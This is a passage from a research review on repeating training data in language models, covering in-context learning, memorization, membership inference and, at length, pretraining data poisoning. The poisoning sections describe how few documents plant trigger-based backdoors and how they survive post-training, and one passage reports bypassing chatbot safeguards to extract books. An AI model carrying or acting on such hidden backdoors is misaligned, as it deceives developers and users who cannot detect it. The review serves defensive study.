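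With natural text, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that more repeated token pairs within the context made induction heads stronger but did not make them appear significantly earlier. They compared only a handful of settings, so they could have missed a modest speedup, but they are unlikely to have missed a fourfold one.

### In-context learning that later disappears

A model can lose in-context learning if it trains long enough on a limited set of tasks, even without repeated passages. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes models that classify an item using labeled examples in the context. The models first learned to read the answer from the context. Much later they came to rely on associations stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when the context always contained the answer. Earlier researchers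 had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, so they did not see it decline.

Whether in-context learning declines depends on task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with urns of colored balls. Each training sequence is a series of random draws from one urn, and the model predicts the next color. The draws are always new, but the urns come from a fixed set, so training can be single-pass over examples and still repeat every task thousands of times.

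Suppose there are only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the model is given the draws red, red and blue. A general solution estimates the share of red from the draws alone. If every share was equally likely beforehand, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. A memorizing solution calculates how likely each of the two urns is to be the source. The probability of these draws is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the second, so there is a 72% chance that they came from the first. The prediction for red is then 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 70%.

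The memorizing solution is better for these two urns, but it fails on a new one. After a long series of draws from an urn that is half red, the general solution approaches the right answer of 50%, while the memorizing solution settles on whichever of the two original urns fits better and predicts 20%.

Both solutions use the context, so testing a model on urns from its training data might not reveal that it had switched from one solution to the other. To detect the switch, the test has to use tasks that were not in training.

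### The trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a competition between the two solutions. The log-odds that the model behaves like the memorizing solution are

γ · t^(1 − α) · ΔL − ΔK.

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK measures how much more complex that solution is, because it has to store every urn. The constants γ and α describe how quickly training evidence accumulates. Early in training, t is small and complexity dominates, so the model behaves like the general solution. As t grows, the advantage in loss takes over. The switch comes when the two terms are equal:

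t* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1 − α)).

Adding tasks makes the memorizing solution more complex, and with enough tasks the two solutions make nearly the same predictions, so ΔL is close to zero. In the urn experiments, the time until the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the switch could take longer than any realistic training run.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on urns, linear regression and classification. They fitted three constants per setting, and the predicted balance between the solutions had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the models' behavior. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more readily. The weakest part of the account is its measure of complexity, because they estimate it by compressing the code and data for each solution, which may not reflect how hard that solution is for a transformer to learn.

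The order of events is the reverse of that in grokking, where both solutions fit the training examples and weight decay favors the general one. With a fixed set of urns, only the memorizing solution reaches the lowest training loss, so longer training moves the model away from the general solution. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern: training loss slowly falls while performance on new tasks gets worse.

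Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified the circuits involved. Their two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The number of different chains in training determined the outcome:

- With few chains, the model memorized them and never learned the best general solution.
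- With an intermediate number, it formed an induction head that worked on new chains, then replaced it with a circuit that recognizes the familiar ones.
- With many chains, the induction head remained.

The lower threshold arises from differences in how quickly the circuits form. Gibson and colleagues have evidence that above the upper threshold, the model can no longer store and retrieve all the chains. They expect general behavior there to last indefinitely, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorization even with many tasks. This difference may not matter for a training run of practical length.

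### What researchers have seen in language models

The sudden formation of induction heads has the best support, since it was observed in models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on natural text. Harm from repeating a small subset of the data has also been shown on natural text, but only in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The speedup from repetition was found in small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

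The closest evidence that in-context learning fades on natural text comes from *Dual Process Learning* (2024), which studies models in the style of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. It tested whether a model could tell from context if a word was a noun or an adjective. The models' ability to do this for entirely new tokens fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while their use of context for tokens that could be either declined much more slowly. This shows that fading doesn't require artificial data, but identifying word classes is very different from the in-context learning of a modern chatbot.

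Olsson and colleagues saw no such decline. Their measure stayed at about 0.4 nats until the end of training, which is somewhat reassuring for models trained on varied text. But the mechanism could still have changed, because the average could stay steady while a model shifted from general copying to recognizing familiar kinds of document.

Training for a few epochs on a large, varied corpus probably leaves induction heads intact. Repeating the corpus adds training steps without adding tasks, which moves a model toward memorization, according to Wurgaft and colleagues. But natural text contains an enormous variety of tasks, so the switch to memorization could take much more training. None of these experiments tracked induction heads in a large language model over several epochs of its whole corpus.

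Deliberate repetition of the best text is harder to judge. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula puts the worst repeat count at about seven, and the Olmo 3 developers repeated web pages up to seven times. However, at 20 tokens per parameter, the repeated subset in that worst case would hold only about 2 billion tokens. The sources that Olmo 3 repeated most as a whole, mathematical web pages and code, are far larger, and by the earlier capacity estimate a model of that size could not memorize all of either one. A small collection repeated many times, such as a set of documents about how the model should behave, is closer to the conditions in which copying suffered. Developers who repeat such a collection could measure prefix matching and the loss on repeated passages during training, since overall loss would show only a small part of the damage.

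## Verbatim memorization and membership inference

Repeating text can matter to the people whose text is in the corpus, even when it hardly changes a model's average loss. A novelist or a hospital patient may want to know whether a model can recite their text, or whether anyone could show that the developer trained on it. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data, and membership inference means telling whether a particular text was in the training set. Both looked difficult for models trained in a single pass, but both get easier when text repeats.

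### How researchers measure them

The usual extraction test takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether its continuation matches the other 50 exactly. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can predict common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could produce the next 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages. Its output matched exactly on 7.5% of passages from its training data and on about 1.8% of comparable passages outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction.

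A membership inference attack gives each text a score, such as how low the model's loss is on that text, and labels the text a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually summarize an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Suppose two members score 5 and 3, and two non-members score 4 and 1. The member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

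AUC measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members overall, but someone claiming that a particular text was in the training data needs to be confident about that text. Researchers therefore also report the share of members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, for example with a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. An attack can have a decent AUC and still find almost no members at that threshold.

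### The reassuring result of 2024

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which are open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained for about one epoch. On a mix of all sources, the attacks' AUC for the largest model was between 0.51 and 0.56. Code was the only source on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

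They gave two main explanations. First, the models had seen a very large amount of text only about once, which leaves little memorization to detect. Second, the boundary between members and non-members is blurry. For example, 33% to 41% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles and research papers also appeared in the training data.

Duan and colleagues had already found that resistance to membership inference weakens when training data is repeated. They attacked 2.8-billion-parameter models from the repetition experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues. Each model had processed 55 billion tokens in total, over one to 14 epochs, and the attacks' success rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs.

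*Position* (2025) still calls verbatim recitation of pretraining data an overrated threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, and lists "minimal epochs" among the reasons attacks do poorly. In a four-epoch run, every text in the corpus appears at least four times, so none falls below that threshold.

### Two passes over half the data

The attacks might also have failed because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger one in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacker trains many reference models, about half of them on data that includes a given text. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses on that text from the models trained on it, and another to the losses from the models that weren't. The score shows which curve better fits the target model's loss. Each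 attack used 128 reference models, and hardly anyone could train that many at the scale of a large model, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what real attacks would achieve. Even so, the AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then trained a model with 44 million parameters for one pass over 2.2 million web documents, and another with the same architecture for two passes over half of them. Both runs processed the same number of tokens.

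| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| One pass over all the documents | 0.620 |
| Two passes over half, measured after the first | 0.628 |
| Two passes over half, measured after the second | 0.744 |

The smaller dataset made little difference until the model trained on it again. Some of the later rise may come from recency, because Hayes and colleagues also found that texts from late in training are easier to detect. On average, the model's last exposure to a text comes halfway through training with one pass and three quarters of the way through with two.

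In a model with 140 million parameters, the membership inference AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. This probably overstates the increase, because the learning rate was still high after the first epoch. A separate model trained for just one epoch, with the learning rate lowered by the end, had an AUC of 0.678. When Hayes and colleagues cut the dataset from 7 million documents to 524,000, leaving only about 1.5 unique tokens per parameter, the AUC reached 0.864 after two epochs and was close to 1 after 13.

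At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model found fewer members after the second pass than after the first, and the larger model showed a similar reversal in later epochs. Repetition made a typical document easier to detect but did not make the attack's most confident guesses more successful. Hayes and colleagues did not explain the reversal, but it is a good reason not to treat a higher AUC as a direct measure of harm to individuals.

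A document can be identified as training data and still be very hard to extract. In a one-epoch model, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores were in the training data. The easiest of these 713 to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being generated in each attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

### What each exposure adds

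*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual exposures in an official training recipe. The researchers reran the final 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with chosen documents. They matched candidate documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. The developers' original run used otherwise identical data in the same order, so it served as a control that had never trained on the inserted documents.

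An attack that used that copy as its reference model reached an AUC of 0.767 after one exposure, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance, consistent with the 2024 result.

Collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted documents. Training for a single pass therefore does little to hide the use of a publisher's archive or a benchmark from an investigator who has a close reference model and comparable unseen texts. The comparable texts are essential because similar papers in the data raised the likelihood of research papers the model had not seen by 0.042 nats per token, while including a paper itself added only 0.023.

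For research papers, Banaei and colleagues also varied the number of exposures.

| Exposures | Effect of inclusion (nats per token) | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect kept growing almost in proportion to the number of exposures up to 32, where it was 0.726. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs. They also don't mean that a flagged paper is probably a member. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 papers, of which 200 were in the training data eight times each. The attack finds about 158 of them and wrongly flags 998 others, so only about one in seven flagged papers was in the training data.

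These results seem to conflict with the reversal that Hayes and colleagues saw at low false-positive rates. But Banaei and colleagues repeated a few long papers within a large body of other text, whereas Hayes and colleagues repeated their whole corpus of mostly short web documents. They also used different models and attacks. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is still uncertain how a second epoch affects an attack's most confident membership predictions for a large model.

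### Hubble: dilution, timing and paraphrase

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of open models for studying memorization. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Half of them were also trained on book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. These added texts made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

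The table shows the AUC of an attack that uses nothing but the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When a text appeared the same number of times in the training data, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 6 billion tokens in the shorter run and once every 31 billion in the longer one, which leaves more time for training on other text to overwrite what the model memorized. The larger models memorized more at every level of duplication.

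Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models that saw the inserted texts only during part of training. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end of training, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

Other evidence makes that advice less certain. Banaei and colleagues followed documents seen once through 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted early had a peak effect of 0.084 nats per token, of which 21% survived, while late ones had a peak of 0.022, of which 82% survived. About 0.018 nats per token remained in both cases, so early placement brought almost no benefit. Because the learning rate was falling to zero, early documents had a larger initial effect, but that effect also had longer to fade. With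 a different schedule, the larger initial effect and the longer fading might not cancel out. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also reports that much of the verbatim memorization in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model happened early in training.

In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of biographies with different paraphrases. The models could still supply personal details, even in response to new kinds of question. At high duplication, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies. Rewording a document thus gives its subject little protection, even if the model can no longer recite the original. This could matter for training recipes like Loopie's, which includes web documents rephrased by another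 model. However, a model trained on paraphrased exam questions still failed to answer the originals.

### How many exposures before a model recites

A model usually needs more exposures to a passage to recite it exactly than to show statistical signs of having trained on it. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data, but the extraction test showed no difference until 16 copies.

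In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models on 83 billion tokens that included excerpts from old books, with 500 excerpts at each exposure count from 1 to 128. Below eight exposures, no model reproduced 50 tokens exactly. At eight, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 50 tokens from two excerpts. At 128, it reproduced 8,000 tokens in a row from 248 of the 500 excerpts when given a 50-token prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model reproduced only one excerpt at length, even at 128 exposures. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that a 3-billion-parameter model needs substantial repetition before anyone can extract a passage.

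These thresholds depend on the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began slightly after the start of the excerpt. The same happened in a 1-billion-parameter model they trained for 80 epochs on only 10,000 excerpts. A model that fails one extraction test may therefore still have memorized the text.

Leaving selected tokens out of the training loss can prevent a model from reciting even repeated text. *Apertus* (2025) used this method for open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that they never learned an unbroken passage. The overlap between the models' output and books inserted into the training data stayed at the level of unrelated books, however often the models had seen the inserted books. The training code has to leave out the same tokens in every epoch, or the model will eventually train on all of them.

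### Whole books in released models

Released models can reproduce far more text verbatim than the low exposure counts in these experiments suggest. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. At short intervals through each book, they calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. It could generate a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

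Commercial chatbots add safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe tests they ran on four chatbots in 2025. In single runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

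*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that further fine-tuning could make models from three providers reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Refusals and output filters can evidently hide memorized text without removing it from the weights.

### Copies or epochs?

None of these book studies shows whether additional epochs caused the memorization. If a corpus contains c copies of a text and the model makes R passes over it, the model trains on the text c × R times, so 20 copies seen once and one copy seen 20 times both give 20 exposures. A popular novel may appear in several book collections, on pirate sites and in thousands of quotations, and the model's developer may also have repeated the books as a high-quality source. Outsiders can't work out c or R from the finished model, and developers rarely publish them.

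Liu and Mireshghallah found that models from different providers memorized the same regions of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. Extra epochs repeat every page of a book equally, so they don't explain why models memorize some pages more than others. Differences in how widely passages are quoted or how easy they are to learn would explain it. Extra epochs could still amplify memorization, since a passage quoted 20 times in the training data is seen 80 times over four passes.

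Counting exposures may not be enough even when the data is public. Chai and Xiong showed that the order and concentration of repeats can change held-out loss when all the counts are equal, though they did not measure extraction. Copies and epochs also differ in how often the rest of the corpus repeats. In Hubble, a text with 16 copies sits among documents that mostly appear once, whereas in a 16-epoch run every document appears 16 times and the model has to fit them all with limited capacity. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would compare inserting copies of some texts among fresh documents with repeating the whole corpus, keeping training tokens and the number and spacing of exposures to those texts the same.

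### Which assurances survive repetition

It is still roughly true that membership inference barely beats chance when an outsider has no reference model and wants to identify one document that the model saw only a few times in training, but this is not true of language models in general. Someone who can test a whole collection of documents, or who has a reference model close to the target, can do much better. Developers of fully open models publish most of what is needed to build such a reference model.

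The claim that models rarely recite text they saw once holds up better, but it must be stated in terms of total exposures rather than copies in the corpus. Over four epochs, a model sees a unique document four times, which is fewer exposures than Xu and colleagues found were needed for any exact 50-token match. It sees a passage with 20 copies 80 times, which makes long recitation a realistic risk for a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models memorize after fewer exposures, and no controlled study has found the threshold for the largest ones.

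Deduplication still helps when training repeats data. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Over four epochs, reducing 20 copies to one lowers the exposures from 80 to four, but deduplication can't lower them below the number of epochs. A developer who deduplicates a corpus and then shows its best documents seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did, returns those documents to the range of exposures at which Banaei and colleagues could detect many repeated papers.

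Deduplication also protects the average document much less than the most copied ones. Hayes and colleagues removed about 4% of a web corpus as duplicates, and the membership inference AUC fell only from 0.683 to 0.680, presumably because most documents had no copies to remove. Removing only exact copies also leaves near-duplicates, and *Merlin* cites an estimate that these contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test of an earlier finding that models can complete some passages word for word even if those exact passages never appeared in training.

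Dilution works only if the added text is new. Five epochs on a 100-billion-token corpus make a run as long as Hubble's 500-billion-token runs, but a sensitive document then appears five times as often and remains the same share of the training data. Placing sensitive documents early in the corpus also fails, because they return in every epoch, including the last. A developer would have to remove them after the first pass to keep whatever benefit early placement has.

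The finding that most models have not memorized most books may not hold for the next model, which matters for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues explain that two US courts held that training can be fair use and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction. A German court held that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that ruling was under appeal when the paper was written. If courts keep looking at specific works, neither an average memorization rate nor a developer's statement that it deduplicated its data will settle a case. The relevant evidence would be a test of whether the model memorized the book in question and the number of times the model was trained on it, across all passes.

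## Data poisoning: a fixed number of documents

Data poisoning means adding training examples to change what a model learns. Anyone who can put text on the public web can try this on models that train on that text. The aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, its developer can run every standard test without finding the backdoor.

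Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. Most of the experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gave the attacker 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion out of every trillion. As training sets grow, poisoning gets harder if its success depends on that share, but easier if it depends on the number of poisoned documents, because a larger training set has more places to insert them.

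### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

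At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up only a small share of the training tokens, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

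Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller model sizes made little difference.

The experiments included no tests between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Producing gibberish is also an easy behavior to learn, and a more complicated one may well need more documents.

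### Samples, shares and training steps

To save compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

Poisoned samples were less effective when concentrated in fewer batches. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, and the attack needed more poisoned samples to succeed when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave the test to others. For example, 512 poisoned samples can fill half of one batch or a tenth of five. One batch produces a single averaged update,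 while five produce successive updates, each starting from the weights left by the one before. When poisoned documents are spread thinly over a long run, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the number of poisoned documents is about the same as the number of gradient steps that include poisoned data.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one example at a time and never repeated any. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They summarized these runs with the formula

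success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p),

where n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. They warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula. The learning rate mattered much more, since raising it 16-fold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

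Other fine-tuning experiments give conflicting results on the role of separate steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned small code-summarization models on 10,000 examples, ten of them poisoned. Average attack success fell from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. This fits the hypothesis, but larger batches also meant fewer updates on clean data, and one model's ordinary summaries became far worse.

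*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. Batches of 16 to 64 never produced the backdoor, while batches of 128 and 256 sometimes did, even though they gave the model fewer steps. The poisoned examples carried a much fainter signal than usual, which may explain the difference, but the number of steps can't be the only factor.

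The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always constant either. Wang and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples with the simplest trigger had a success rate of over 60% in datasets of up to 300,000 examples, but under 3% in a dataset of 454,000.

### Whether the behavior lasts

A backdoor from pretraining affects users only if it survives the rest of training. Once the German backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, and its success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they compared only three arrangements, too few to show why. In a related test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount.

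Training aimed directly at the unwanted behavior works faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose such examples, and ordinary training may not remove it. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised a model's task success by about 10 percentage points, but a backdoor added by fine-tuning still worked nearly 100% of the time. *Train Once, Answer All* describes an earlier result in which a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

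The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of three sizes on it for one epoch, and then post-trained them on clean data. The table shows the results for the setting where the planted behavior lasted best.

| Parameters | Prompts that produced the behavior at least once in 32 attempts | Share of single attempts |
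|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 11% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 51% |

Results varied between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model size on the first measure. The models could hardly show the behavior until post-training taught them the chat format, so the figures reflect both how well a model learned the behavior and how well it kept it. In single runs with 250 poisoned documents, the behavior never appeared after post-training at any model size.

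Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one of two rival companies, with no trigger, and measured the effect before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

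The two studies differ in the behavior they planted, the range of model sizes, and how much they repeated the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues filled the poisoned share of their corpus by repeating 40 short texts many times, whereas Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. Varied poison might last better in large models, but neither study tested this.

### Exposures or distinct documents

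If a developer trains for three epochs on a corpus with 100 poisoned documents, the model sees a poisoned document 300 times, more than the 250 that were enough in a single pass. But only 100 of those documents are different, and 100 were too few in a single pass. The main result of Souly and colleagues doesn't show whether the number of exposures or the number of different documents matters, because the two are equal when each document appears once.

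No pretraining experiment has tested whether poisoning depends on total exposures or on the number of distinct poisoned documents, so the arguments for each are indirect. The hypothesis about gradient steps supports counting exposures, since every epoch adds another step on each document. Chai and Xiong's finding that ordinary tokens are worth about as much in the second epoch as fresh ones also supports this. However, a model can fit a repeated document by memorizing its wording, without learning to respond to the trigger in other contexts. Models rarely memorize a long passage after three exposures, so this objection is stronger at 10 or 20 epochs.

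A repeat could also be worth a fraction η of a new document. Three epochs over 100 documents would then equal 100 + 200η new ones, so reaching 250 would require η to be at least 0.75.

Extra epochs repeat the clean text as well as the poison, so the poison's share of the data stays the same. Putting three copies of each poisoned document into a single-pass corpus would almost triple that share, but the single-pass results suggest that the share hardly matters. Besides diluting the poison, clean data can help the model learn the poisoned behavior. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appears, and it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it did so 72% of the time. They suggest that the clean examples, which lack the name, help the model attribute the behavior to the name rather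 than the task.

The same experiments contain the closest thing to a direct test. In each pair of rows below, the total number of exposures is equal.

| Clean examples in the mix | Distinct poisoned examples | Passes | Exposures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 84% |
| Yes | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 72% and 77% (two sets of runs) |
| No | 75,000 | 10 | 750,000 | 52% (at its peak) |
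| No | 15,000 | 50 | 750,000 | 0% |

With clean examples included, ten passes over a tenth of the data worked almost as well as one pass over all of it. The difference is probably noise, since two sets of runs at another setting averaged 59% and 37%. Without clean examples, which Clarke and colleagues tested on a different model, repeating examples did not make up at all for having fewer distinct ones. Pretraining data contains plenty of clean text, so the runs with clean examples seem closer to pretraining. But these are small fine-tuning experiments with thousands of poisoned examples, none containing any German, and the results may not carry over to 100 documents in a pretraining corpus.

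Graf and colleagues show that repeating just 40 texts during pretraining can have a broad effect. If the texts average about 50 tokens, the smallest model saw each one roughly 13, 130 or 1,300 times, depending on the share of poison. Its preference for the favored company rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively, on questions that were not in the training data, so it had learned more than the texts' wording. The researchers did not try a larger number of different texts, so the result doesn't show how the effect of repeating a text compares with that of adding a new one.

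Other fine-tuning studies have varied the number of epochs without a matched run on new examples:

- With five poisoned examples, two of the code models that Wang and colleagues trained almost never showed the backdoor in the first three epochs, and then learned it. In a third model, success fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. They suspect that the model had begun to memorize the five examples whole and no longer recognized the trigger in new code.
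- Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, trained a model on feedback from a backdoored teacher. With ten poisoned prompts, the backdoor's success rate went from near zero at epoch 8 to about 67% at epoch 16. The model wrote new responses in every epoch, so these were not exact repeats.
- In *PoisonBench* (2024), going from one epoch of preference training to as many as five brought only small and uneven gains for the attacker.

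More epochs often help a backdoor form during fine-tuning, though too many can weaken it. The rule that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of documents has not been tested for pretraining on repeated data. If the attack depends on the total number of exposures, four epochs would lower the number of documents needed from 250 to about 63. As with memorization, deduplication would not prevent this reduction.

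### An experiment that would settle it

A model with 600 million parameters would be large enough, since 250 documents had the same effect on it as on the largest model. Training it once on 12 billion tokens takes about 1/470 of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter run. The planted behavior could be harmless, such as switching language.

| Run | Clean text | Distinct poisoned documents | Times each appears | Total exposures |
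|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 billion tokens, once | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 12 billion tokens, once | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| C | 12 billion tokens, once | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| D | 4 billion tokens, three times | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| E | 4 billion tokens, three times | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The poisoning should fail in run A and succeed in run B. If either result differs, the chosen behavior needs different numbers of poisoned documents. If the poisoning then works as well in run C as in B, the number of exposures matters, and if it fails as in A, the variety of the poisoned documents matters. Run D is ordinary three-epoch training, so a difference between C and D would show the effect of repeating the clean text. Run E tests whether varied poison still works when the clean text repeats, by using 100 new poisoned documents in each epoch.

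The copies in run C should be as far apart as those in run D. Every run should have at most one poisoned document per batch and use the same learning-rate schedule. Researchers would need several random seeds and more than one document count, because 300 exposures may be close to the threshold. They should also test the trigger both in new contexts and after the openings of the poisoned documents. A model that responds only after those openings has memorized the documents without learning the backdoor.

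*Gaperon* (2025) already provides part of the single-pass half of this comparison. It describes open English-French models whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers and trained on each poisoned sample once. Someone would still have to train matching models for several epochs.

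## Teaching facts and values through documents

Developers also add documents to training to teach a model facts or shape how it behaves. They can generate thousands of different documents or, more cheaply, write a few and repeat them. Varied documents appear to teach facts better, although repetition can replace a surprising number of them. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches for teaching values.

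### Reciting a biography without knowing the facts

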